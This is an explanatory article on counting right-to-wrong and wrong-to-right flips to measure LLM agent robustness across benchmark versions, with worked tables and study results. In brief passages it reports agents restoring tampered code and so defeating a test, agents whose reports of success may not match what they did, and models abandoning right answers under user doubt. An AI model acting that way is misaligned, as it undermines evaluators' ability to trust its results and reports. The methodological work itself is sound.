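# Counting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes to measure the robustness of LLM agents across benchmark versions

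## The four counts and what accuracy hides

Counting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes compares two evaluations of the same AI agent task by task. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks, then on another version of the same tasks, and records which ones it gets right each time. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of tasks the agent got right. Accuracy can stay the same while many individual results change, because gains and losses can cancel out. The counts show these changes, which matter because an agent that solves a task but fails a harmless rewording of it is hard to rely on, whatever its accuracy.

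### Agents, tasks and benchmark versions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only write. It becomes an agent when other software, called a harness or sometimes a scaffold, lets it act. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands or searches the model writes, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished or time runs out. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the harness and the model together.

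There is good evidence that the harness affects an agent's robustness. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each in two harnesses, on fixing bugs after the surrounding code had been rewritten without changing its behaviour. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by the rewriting in the mini-SWE agent harness, but the most affected in OpenCode. An evaluator who changes the harness between two tests is therefore testing a different agent, even if the model is the same.

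A benchmark is a collection of tasks with rules for scoring them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam, using the example of Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer. Each Terminal-Bench task has a written instruction, a prepared computer environment, a known correct solution, limits on time and computing power, and a test that runs after the agent stops. The grader marks the result right or wrong. In coding it is usually a program, but it can be a person or another language model. A good grader checks what the agent did rather than what it reported. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

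A run is one attempt at one task, and a round is one pass over all the tasks in a benchmark version. An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even if nothing has changed. Its success probability on a task is the chance that it solves the task in one run under fixed conditions. The same agent may have a success probability of 90% on one task and 50% on another.

Benchmarks get new versions for several reasons, the most obvious being to fix faulty tasks. When Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed fixing, although people had reviewed the benchmark and tested it adversarially before its release. In one task, the grader checked that a database file was byte-for-byte unchanged, a requirement missing from the instruction. Other tasks had broken because a software package or website they relied on had changed. The repaired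 version is Terminal-Bench 2.1. Sierra, the company behind the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench, has also added a broad set of fixes from users to its airline, retail and telecom tasks.

Evaluators also change tasks on purpose, to find out what an agent's success depends on. They can reword the instruction or generate new variants of the task. Mahmud and colleagues did the latter with a program that renames variables, swaps the branches of a conditional or inserts code that never runs, while keeping the tests that judge the result the same. Sometimes evaluators replace a benchmark because it is no longer a useful measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended moving from that benchmark of real software problems to another, SWE-bench Pro, because of contamination, meaning that some of the material had appeared in models' training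 data.

A new benchmark "version" can be anything from a set of fixes to a largely new exam. Terminal-Bench 3.0 was largely a new and harder exam of 74 tasks. The model Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to the Terminal-Bench maintainers. Because the exams differed so much, this drop is not evidence of fragility. With version 4.0, the maintainers explained a numbering rule that helps distinguish kinds of change. A change in the first number means that agents must run again, a change in the second means that saved work only needs regrading, and a change in the third means that old results still stand. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and dropped 8. The dropped tasks have no second result, so they cannot be included in a comparison of individual results.

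### The two-by-two table

For a task that appears in both versions, two rounds leave four possibilities:

| | Right in round 2 | Wrong in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in round 1** | RR | RW (losses) |
| **Wrong in round 1** | WR (gains) | WW |

The counts in the four cells add up to N, the number of tasks compared. A flip is either a loss, meaning a task that went from right to wrong, or a gain, meaning a task that went from wrong to right.

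Accuracy is (RR + RW) / N in the first round and (RR + WR) / N in the second. Subtracting the first from the second cancels RR and leaves (WR − RW) / N. The change in accuracy therefore depends on the difference between gains (WR) and losses (RW), not on how many of each there were.

Take two agents that each face 100 tasks and score 60% in both rounds:

| | RR | RW | WR | WW | Round 1 | Round 2 |
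|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 60% |

Agent A solved the same 60 tasks on both versions. Agent B lost 20 tasks and gained 20 others, so a user who relied on it for the 60 tasks it first solved would have seen a third of them fail. On 100 tasks, two scores of 60% are compatible with any number of losses from 0 to 40, as long as the gains match. The table has four counts, and the two accuracies and N give only three constraints on them, so they don't determine the number of losses.

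Changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training, can change individual answers without changing accuracy. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT twice to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, with only the seed changed. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy was 86.03% both before and after, yet 4.17% of the examples had gone from right to wrong. Since accuracy did not move, about as many must have gone from wrong to right.

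A rising score can also hide losses. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with a larger model on a test of some 40,000 question pairs, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the examples, over a thousand, went from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, start from the same problem in more recent models, where an update can clearly improve average performance and still get wrong some questions that the old model got right.

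Changing the benchmark while keeping the agent produces the same mixture. Most of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested scored higher on the repaired Terminal-Bench, but the two weakest scored lower. Five of the 28 repaired tasks accounted for more than 60% of the total movement in pass rates across those tasks. Pass rates on the other 23 moved less, and in both directions.

### Capability, consistency and robustness

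Agent B's 40 flips alone don't show that it is fragile, because the number of flips depends on capability and consistency as well as robustness. Capability is how often the agent is right, measured by its average success probability over the tasks. Consistency is whether it gets the same result when nothing changes, measured by how close its success probability on each task is to 0 or 1. An agent that fails the same task every time is therefore perfectly consistent on it. Robustness is whether the agent succeeds as often when something irrelevant changes, such as the phrasing of a request, measured by how little its success probability on each task moves.

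In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring these separately. They tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks, running every task five times and turning off random sampling where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but they varied considerably in how well they handled paraphrased instructions.

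Researchers often use "consistency" to mean more than a stable result. In the survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), consistency also includes taking a similar path through the task. The four counts ignore the path, so two successes by quite different routes still count as one RR.

Agent B's row could come from an erratic agent. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of the tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 80, in both versions. It will solve about 60 tasks per round. About a quarter of the 80 uncertain tasks will come out right twice, a quarter right then wrong, a quarter wrong then right, and a quarter wrong twice. Adding the 20 tasks it always solves gives expected counts of 40, 20, 20 and 20, even though the new version had no effect on the agent.

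The same row could come from an agent that is perfectly consistent within each version but not robust to the change between them. Such an agent would solve the same 60 tasks in every run on the old version and another fixed set of 60 in every run on the new version, with 40 tasks in both sets.

The changes may also come entirely from the grader. If the new grader accepts 20 solutions that the old one rejected, and rejects 20 that the old one accepted, an agent that submits identical work twice also gets 40, 20, 20, 20. Real repairs do change results in both directions. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, some graders began to accept valid solutions they had previously rejected, and others stopped giving credit for work that did not deserve it.

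The table records changes in results but does not by itself show which property caused them. Mahmud and colleagues argue that, on a single task, a passing run on the original code and a failing run on a variant are not enough to blame the variant, because the agent might have failed anyway. They therefore ran the agent repeatedly on both. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The effect is real, but much smaller than counting failures after successes without repeated runs might suggest.

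The standard scores can also hide losses. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on it, and average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The erratic agent would correctly get a low score, 0.2, and the brittle agent would get 1. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. Both agents went from 60% to 60%, so both get 1. The brittle agent therefore gets perfect scores for consistency and robustness, even though it lost a third of the tasks it could do. The four counts can reveal losses that gains cancel out in the accuracy ratio, provided someone also measures how often the agent flips when nothing has changed.

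### Where the table comes from

The table is much older than language models. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging the difference between two correlated percentages, such as two measured on the same people. He saw that cases with the same result both times don't help show whether the percentages differ, and the test named after him uses only the losses and the gains. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compare this kind of paired data to results from testing the same patients before and after a treatment.

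Machine learning researchers adopted the counts to check model updates. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared old and new versions of image classifiers and sorted the results into both right, both wrong, "positive flips" (gains) and "negative flips" (losses). Xie and colleagues applied negative flips to language models a year later. In 2024, other researchers proposed using flips to measure how much compression changes a model.

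In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers within a single conversation. They counted how many answers changed from correct to incorrect and how many from incorrect to correct. On school mathematics problems, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.7%. But the model had changed about a quarter of its answers, and more of them went from correct to incorrect than the reverse.

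A month later, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) presented the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, a simulated user challenged it, and the model then confirmed or changed its answer. Across ten models, seven kinds of question and five challenges, models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The rate of change depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was 27% after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

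The figures for GPT-4 show why one needs counts as well as rates. Its accuracy dropped by 6.4 points even though it changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. Because it had started with 88% right, 10% of its right answers is about nine in every hundred questions, while 30% of its wrong answers is only three or four.

FlipFlop is a precursor of the method for agents, not an instance of it. The model could see its first answer and the user's doubt when it answered again, so the experiment measured how readily a model gives way to doubt. An agent tested on two versions of a benchmark starts afresh on each. Laban and colleagues also use "flip" differently, to mean any changed answer. In a question with four options, that includes a change from one wrong option to another, which the two-by-two table counts as WW and not as a flip.

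Evaluators combine three existing practices to apply the method to agents, and no single paper introduced the combination. They pair results as in McNemar's test, count negative flips as in research on model updates, and repeat runs, as agent researchers do, to distinguish chance from fragility.

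## Choosing the two rounds and matching the tasks

A task's result can flip because of chance, the agent or the grader, so what the four counts measure depends on what the evaluator changed between the rounds.

### Kinds of second round

| Second round | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Nothing | How often do results flip by chance? |
| Reworded task | The phrasing of the instruction | Does success depend on the wording? |
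| Changed tool or environment | Tool names, data formats, files, faults | Does success depend on the surroundings? |
| Repaired task | Whatever was faulty | How does the agent do on a corrected benchmark? |
| New grader, same runs | Only the scoring | How much does the score depend on the grader? |
| Fresh variant | A newly generated version of the task | Does success carry over to a version the agent has not seen? |

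Rerunning an agent on identical tasks measures consistency rather than robustness. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, also separates the two. Repairing a task or replacing a grader changes the benchmark, so results can change even though the agent is the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) rescored 800 saved runs under newer criteria, and 77 results changed without any agent running again. Only rewordings, changed surroundings and fresh variants test robustness, and only if the task still requires the same thing.

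When a task is reworded, a harness can mishandle the new phrase even if the model understands it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a harness that matched each request to a list of steps and told the agent which steps were already done. When "place the main equipment order" was changed to "the major equipment acquisition", the harness matched the request to a different step, and the agent skipped an order it still had to place. The same model understood the new phrase when it worked from the plain transcript. The failure matters to the agent's users, but a better model would not fix it.

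Changes to an agent's environment include reordering the fields in a database's reply, renaming a tool's parameters or making a tool time out. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes the workspace partway through a coding task. It saves the state of a run, then continues from there twice, once with the workspace unchanged and once with an update. The two continuations share a history, so luck earlier in the run cannot explain a difference between them. Across 17 coding agents, the continuation with the update often failed when the unchanged one succeeded.

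A fresh variant may keep the original answer or have a new one. Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem tests the same skill but changes the correct answer and perhaps the difficulty, so the two problems are not strictly comparable. For this reason, *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests how agents respond to a correction partway through a task, keeps the final target and the scorer the same.

### Rewriting code without changing the task

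Mahmud and colleagues went to unusual lengths to show that their second version posed the same task. Each of their tasks has a code repository with a bug, a description of the bug and two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and must pass after the fix. The other already passes and must keep passing. A program called the generator produces each variant of the repository in three steps:

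1. It picks 3 of 14 transformations, such as renaming variables, at random.
2. It picks the files to change. It always includes the files that the reference fix edits, and adds others with a probability that it draws afresh for each transformation. Some variants therefore differ in a few places and others throughout the repository.
3. In each chosen file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation applies.

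Two of the transformations plant decoys, such as a do-nothing method whose name comes from the bug description. The researchers capped how many files each decoy could reach because, without the cap, agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original code, which defeated the purpose of the test.

Their Proposition 1 states that every variant the generator can produce has the same test files as the original and behaves the same. Two versions behave the same if, on any input, they return the same value or raise the same error, and have the same effects outside the program. The proof goes through the generator's instructions one by one. Only one instruction changes the repository, and it edits source files, never tests. The generator uses only transformations that preserve behaviour, so each edited copy behaves like the one before it, and therefore like the original after any finite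 number of edits.

The proof assumes that each transformation preserves behaviour, which can be hard to ensure. Changing a + b to b + a is harmless for numbers, but if a and b are pieces of text, it turns "sunflower" into "flowersun". The generator therefore makes this swap only when it can determine that both values have a safe type. To check the transformations, the researchers applied each one wherever they could in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. They also ran each variant's own tests before giving it to an agent. Tests cover only some inputs, so these checks are good evidence that the transformations preserve behaviour, but they don't prove it.

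Mahmud and colleagues measure robustness by degradation, the fall in an agent's success probability when the code changes. For task i,

Δᵢ = pᵢ(original) − average of pᵢ(variant) over all variants

If an agent solves the original task 90% of the time and the variants 80% of the time on average, its degradation is 10 percentage points. The average degradation over tasks is the expected net change with its sign reversed.

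The experiment covered 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each of the eight agents ran 20 times on each original task and once on each of its 20 variants, for 17,280 runs in all. Average performance was lower on the variants in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent and benchmark. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the mini-SWE agent harness on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. The same agent dropped only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. A few results improved sharply. For example, MiniMax M2.5 in OpenCode solved one task 55 percentage points more often after it was rewritten.

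The rewriting raised costs more consistently than it lowered success. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs became more expensive for all eight agents, by up to 23%. The four counts do not include cost, so evaluators who care about it need to record it separately.

Each variant was deliberately used only once. With N variants and R runs in total, the variance of the estimated success rate on a task is σ²/N + ν/R, where σ² is how much the success probability varies between variants and ν is the average chance variation within one variant. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate is therefore most precise when every run uses a new variant. However, with one run per variant, an evaluator cannot tell whether a failure came from the variant or from chance.

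The results are only suggestive, because the six statistically significant drops rest on approximate confidence intervals. The researchers also derived an exact bound, but its margin of 7 to 8 points is larger than any average drop they observed. They chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, so that there would be right results that could turn wrong. An evaluator who selects tasks this way should not reuse the selection runs as round 1, because that round would contain no wrong results and every change would be from right to wrong.

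In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed more of what the agent reads and found larger drops. They reworded the bug report, renamed the repository's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug. For each kind of change, reviewers inspected 100 sampled tasks and confirmed that the task was the same. All four changes together lowered four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Three of the models were also tested on each change separately. Rewording lowered their scores by at most 2 points, and renaming lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4.

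Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had partly relied on familiarity with these well-known repositories. But the renaming may also have made the code harder to understand. In one of their examples, the class name QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, which no longer suggests a set of queries. To check for this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% with or without the changes. This supports the familiarity explanation only weakly, because 17.27% is just 19 tasks. The model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and losing the same proportion here would have meant solving only four or five fewer tasks.

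### Choosing what to perturb

Agents read much more than code, and *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes to what they read by target and type. The target is the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. The three types are removing something the agent needs, adding something irrelevant, and making something incorrect. Combining the four targets with the three types gives 12 kinds of change, each of which alters only one target.

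One language model writes the edit and another checks it against the original. The checker must confirm that only the intended target changed, that the goal and correct answer are the same, that the agent can still solve the task, and that the task still runs. If any check fails, the edit is rejected and the process starts again. Other evaluators may find this checklist useful, but Mahmud and colleagues ran the tests, which gives stronger evidence than a language model's judgement.

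Only the irrelevant additions leave the agent's task unchanged. If information is missing or wrong, the agent also has to notice and recover. In one finance task, the correct calculation was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or 5,871.6 million dollars. After the edit removed the 17.1 from the agent's notes, the agent answered 4.5 × 466, or 2,097. It could have found the number in a slide deck or asked the user, so failing to handle the missing information is a real weakness. An evaluator should report such failures in a separate table from those caused by harmless changes.

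Xu and colleagues tested ten models in one harness on 25 tasks each from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and Toolathlon, where agents use a range of software tools. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Models with similar original scores sometimes dropped by very different amounts. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

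Among the five models with detailed results, changing the procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. Small edits could also do more harm than large ones. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one, though each figure comes from only about 20 cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description is worse because the tool still works and no error message appears.

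Xu and colleagues also read all 30 pairs of runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task and failed the edited one. In 27 of the failed runs the agent expressed no doubt about any value or conclusion, and it never suspected that its input had been altered. Some of these RW cases may be due to chance. Each model ran only once on each version of a task, so their claim that any difference within a pair is due to the edit is too strong. The overall decline is more convincing, since all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks.

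### Matching tasks and fixing the conditions

To fill the table, the evaluator must match each result to its task, so every task needs an identifier that stays the same across versions, even if its title or position changes. The evaluator keeps one record for each run of each task, with the benchmark version, the result and how the run ended.

The evaluator also marks every task whose instructions, environment, answer or grader changed. Buchanan and colleagues recommend giving each benchmark release a number and each task a digest, a short code computed from the task's files that changes when the files do. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, they listed which parts of each repaired task had changed. A digest cannot detect changes outside the files, such as an update to a website the task uses. Rerunning the reference solution in each round can catch many of these changes.

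Tasks that differ only in presentation belong in the main table, while those with new requirements, answers or grading need a separate one. Tasks that appear in only one version stay out of both tables, and the evaluator reports how many there were and how the agent did on them. Including them in the accuracy figures can make the agent seem to improve when it hasn't. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new version drops ten that it always failed, its accuracy rises from 60% to 67% although it solves the same 60 tasks.

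Apart from the change under test, both rounds should have the same:

- model snapshot, meaning the exact release of the model, with the same sampling and reasoning settings
- harness version, prompts and tools
- limits on time, tokens and steps, and the same computing power
- grader, including the judge's model snapshot and prompt if the judge is a language model
- rules for retrying failed runs

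Time limits can matter as much as the choice of harness. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 at the standard time limit, but the gap closed when both had much more time. A slower server could have a similar effect even if the official limit stays the same, so it is better to alternate runs from the two rounds than to finish one round weeks before the other.

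### Timeouts, crashes and missing grades

If an agent runs out of time or memory under the agreed limits, the run counts, and the grader should score whatever the agent left behind. In the data of Buchanan and colleagues, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that reached the grader passed. If the model provider's service goes down, the evaluator should repeat the run, because the failure is not evidence of whether the agent could do the task.

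*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, follows this rule. It excluded 345 runs that had ended in service failures, cancellations or similar errors, and filled the 768 places in its results with completed runs chosen by finishing time and status, never by score. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, retries only failures that occur before the agent starts work. An agent that damages the environment so badly that the grader cannot run gets zero, because otherwise it could get another attempt by causing damage.

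Applying different rules to the two rounds can make an agent's performance appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose an agent scores 60% in both rounds on 100 tasks, with 10 losses (right to wrong) and 10 gains (wrong to right). In round 2, 15 of its 40 failures are timeouts, 8 of them on tasks it solved in round 1. If the evaluator scored timeouts in round 1 as wrong but drops these 15 tasks from the table, 2 losses and 10 gains remain. Now suppose instead that there are no timeouts, but a server fault crashes ten runs in round 2 and the evaluator scores them as wrong. Without the fault, five of those tasks would have been right in both rounds, three wrong in both, one a loss and one a gain. Scoring the crashes as wrong raises the losses to 15 and lowers the gains to 9.

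| Treatment of round 2 | RR | RW | WR | WW | N | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| 15 timeouts dropped | 50 | 2 | 10 | 23 | 85 | 14% | +9.4 points |
| 10 server crashes scored as wrong | 45 | 15 | 9 | 31 | 100 | 24% | −6 points |

Dropping the timeouts makes the agent appear to improve by 9.4 points, because it removes most of the losses and none of the gains. Scoring the crashes as failures makes the agent appear to get worse by 6 points. Dropping timeouts from both rounds would treat the rounds equally, but would hide tasks the agent lost because it had become too slow. If the evaluator cannot repeat a crashed run, it is safest to leave that task out of the table and report how many tasks were left out.

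*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) kept every error in its results, including five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out for both harnesses it compared. This prevents selective exclusion, but those five tasks would count as WW in a two-by-two table whatever the agents had done.

Requiring complete data can also change which tasks remain. Xu and colleagues used only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, because not all runs of the others had finished within the computing budget. If slow tasks were less likely to finish, the results mostly reflect quick ones.

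Missing grades are harder to spot, because software may store them as failures. Liu found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, where a general-purpose harness trailed a specialised one by 13 percentage points on airline customer-service tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose harness often stopped without formally ending it, so only 51% of its runs received a grade, compared with 98% for the specialised harness. After Liu graded the rest, the general-purpose harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that reached the grader next to every score. In a two-round comparison, the evaluator should report that share for each round.

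## Filling the table and computing the rates

Once every matched task has a valid result in both rounds, filling the table only requires counting. Choosing which rates to compute from it takes more care, because the rates are calculated over different sets of tasks, and the same agent can look steady by one rate and fragile by another. The results of *AGIBenchmark*, published in November 2026, are an example.

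### A worked example with 360 pairs

The benchmark has 24 tasks, three in each of eight areas such as travel, finance and software. The researchers tested 15 configurations, each an open-weight model running in the OpenHands harness on particular hardware. Every configuration attempted every task once in each of two rounds. In round 1, the agent had the final information from the start. In round 2, it began with one outdated piece of information and received an explicit correction when it first used that information.

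In one finance task, for example, the agent must order office chairs from the cheapest supplier that meets the buyer's conditions. In round 1 the buyer wants 44 chairs. In round 2 the buyer asks for 36, but when the agent first looks up a quote, a notice raises the number to 44. The larger order qualifies for a cheaper price tier at a different supplier, so an agent that sticks to the outdated number fails. Most corrections arrive before the agent has committed to anything, so round 2 mainly tests whether it takes in new information, and less often whether it can undo its own work.

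Fifteen configurations and 24 tasks make 360 pairs of results. Round 1 had 129 successes, of which 52 became failures in round 2 and 77 stayed successes (RR). Of the 231 first-round failures, 20 became successes and 211 stayed failures.

| | Right after correction | Wrong after correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with final information** | RR = 77 | RW = 52 | 129 |
| **Wrong with final information** | WR = 20 | WW = 211 | 231 |
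| **Total** | 97 | 263 | 360 |

Dividing the totals, 129 and 97, by 360 gives accuracies of 35.8% and 26.9%, which should match the accuracies computed separately for each round. If they don't, some tasks are probably missing or paired wrongly.

All the usual summaries come from these four counts:

| Summary | Formula | Value here | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (RW + WR) / N | 72/360 = 20.0% | How often results changed |
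| Agreement | (RR + WW) / N | 288/360 = 80.0% | How often results stayed the same |
| Net change | (WR − RW) / N | −32/360 = −8.9 points | How far accuracy moved |
| Loss rate | RW / (RR + RW) | 52/129 = 40.3% | How often the agent failed tasks it had solved |
| Recovery rate | WR / (WR + WW) | 20/231 = 8.7% | How often the agent solved tasks it had failed |
| Share of flips that are losses | RW / (RW + WR) | 52/72 = 72.2% | Which way the changes went |
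| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | 0.54 | How far agreement exceeds what the two accuracies alone would produce |

### Flip rate, agreement and net change

Agreement is one minus the flip rate, so only one of them needs to be reported. Neither distinguishes losses from gains. Huang and Zhang (2026) raise this objection in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of models whose users push back on their answers. In that setting, a single flip rate counts correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a right answer. Net change shows whether gains or losses are larger, but not how many of each there were, because they cancel out.

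Three of the configurations had the same net change, a drop of three tasks out of 24:

| Configuration | RR | RW | WR | WW | Net change | Flip rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | −12.5 points | 54.2% | 47.1% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 16 | −12.5 points | 20.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 21 | −12.5 points | 12.5% | 100% |

Gemma 4 E4B has the lowest flip rate of the three models, even though it failed every task it had previously solved. Its flip rate is low because it had solved only three tasks, and the 21 it failed both times count as stable.

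Two configurations, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and LFM2.5 8B, solved no tasks in either round, so their agreement is perfect. Nemotron's failures were largely a software problem, since it often wrote tool calls in a format the model server did not recognise. Removing both configurations raises the overall flip rate from 20.0% to 23.1% and the recovery rate from 8.7% to 10.9%. The loss rate stays at 40.3% because its denominator excludes tasks that an agent never solved.

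*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) uses RR / N, which it calls "correctness agreement" and which gives no credit for repeated failure. The paper studies quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. For the 360 pairs, RR / N is 21.4%. However, RR / N can never exceed the lower of the two accuracies, so a low value may only mean that the agent is weak.

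### The flip rates that two accuracies allow

If only the two accuracies are available, they still limit what the flip rate could have been. Call them A1 and A2, and let r stand for RR / N. Losses are then A1 − r of all tasks and gains are A2 − r, so

flip rate = A1 + A2 − 2r

The flip rate is lowest when r is as large as possible. Since r cannot exceed either accuracy, its maximum is the smaller of A1 and A2, so the lowest flip rate is |A1 − A2|. Every flip then goes in the same direction.

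The flip rate is highest when r is as small as possible. One limit is that r cannot be negative, so the flip rate cannot exceed A1 + A2. The other comes from WW / N, which equals 1 − A1 − A2 + r and cannot be negative either. So r must be at least A1 + A2 − 1, and substituting that into the formula gives 2 − A1 − A2. Together,

|A1 − A2| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of A1 + A2 and 2 − A1 − A2

Rababah and colleagues prove the corresponding limits on r. In *AGIBenchmark*, the accuracies of 35.8% and 26.9% mean that between 32 and 226 of the 360 pairs could have flipped, and 72 did.

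When an agent's accuracy is 50% on both versions, any flip rate from 0% to 100% is possible. An agent that scores 95% on both versions, or 5% on both, can have a flip rate of at most 10%. A low flip rate at either extreme is therefore weak evidence of stability.

### Loss rate and recovery rate

The loss rate is the share of the tasks an agent first solved that it then failed. It is often the most useful summary for someone deciding whether to rely on the agent. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls it the harm rate and pairs it with the recovery rate. Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers without any new information, and counted how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

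The two rates determine the net change once the first-round accuracy is known. Losses make up A1 × loss rate of all tasks, and gains make up (1 − A1) × recovery rate, so

net change = (1 − A1) × recovery rate − A1 × loss rate

Two of Zhang's results show how much the change in accuracy depends on A1. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 17.4% of questions correctly. It recovered 35.0% of its wrong answers and lost 19.1% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% correctly. It also recovered 35.0% of its wrong answers and lost only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The larger model had so few wrong answers to recover that, at that recovery rate, losing more than 4.2% of its right answers would lower its accuracy.

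A loss rate can be based on very few tasks, so an evaluator should give the counts next to the rate. Gemma 4 E4B's 100%, for example, would be reported with "3 of 3". GLM-4.7-Flash also lost all four tasks it had solved, but it gained three others, so its total fell by only one. Three configurations solved nothing in round 1, so their loss rates are undefined.

The denominator also differs between agents. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) use one minus the loss rate in *MAGMA-Bench*, a test of agents that control simulated robots, and warn that because of this difference it must be read together with the success rate. An agent that solves only the easiest tasks may keep all of them, while a stronger agent loses some of the harder tasks that the weaker one never solved. Some first-round successes are also lucky and would fail in an identical rerun.

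When results from several agents are pooled, the strongest agents affect the loss rate most because they supply the most first-round successes. The two best configurations supplied 44 of the 129 successes and lost only 7 of them. The pooled loss rate is 40.3%, while the average across the twelve configurations with at least one first-round success is 49.9%. The pooled rate gives each success equal weight, while the average gives each configuration equal weight. Either is reasonable if the report states which one it uses.

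The loss rate is easy to confuse with the relative fall in accuracy, which Xu and colleagues use to compare benchmarks with different scoring scales. For results scored right or wrong, this fall is (A1 − A2) / A1, or (RW − WR) / (RR + RW). Here it is 32/129, or 24.8%, which is lower than the loss rate because the 20 gains offset 20 of the losses. The loss rate better describes the risk to a user whose task already works, because a gain on another task doesn't help that user if theirs now fails.

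The share of flips that are losses is above 50% exactly when accuracy falls, but it doesn't measure how common flips are. Five losses and two gains give 71%, close to the 72% here, whether they occurred among 20 tasks or 20,000. A significance test uses the counts of losses and gains.

### Cohen's kappa

Two rounds will agree on many tasks even if their results are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree 90.5% of the time, because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied it to right and wrong answers from people and image-recognition networks, under the name "error consistency".

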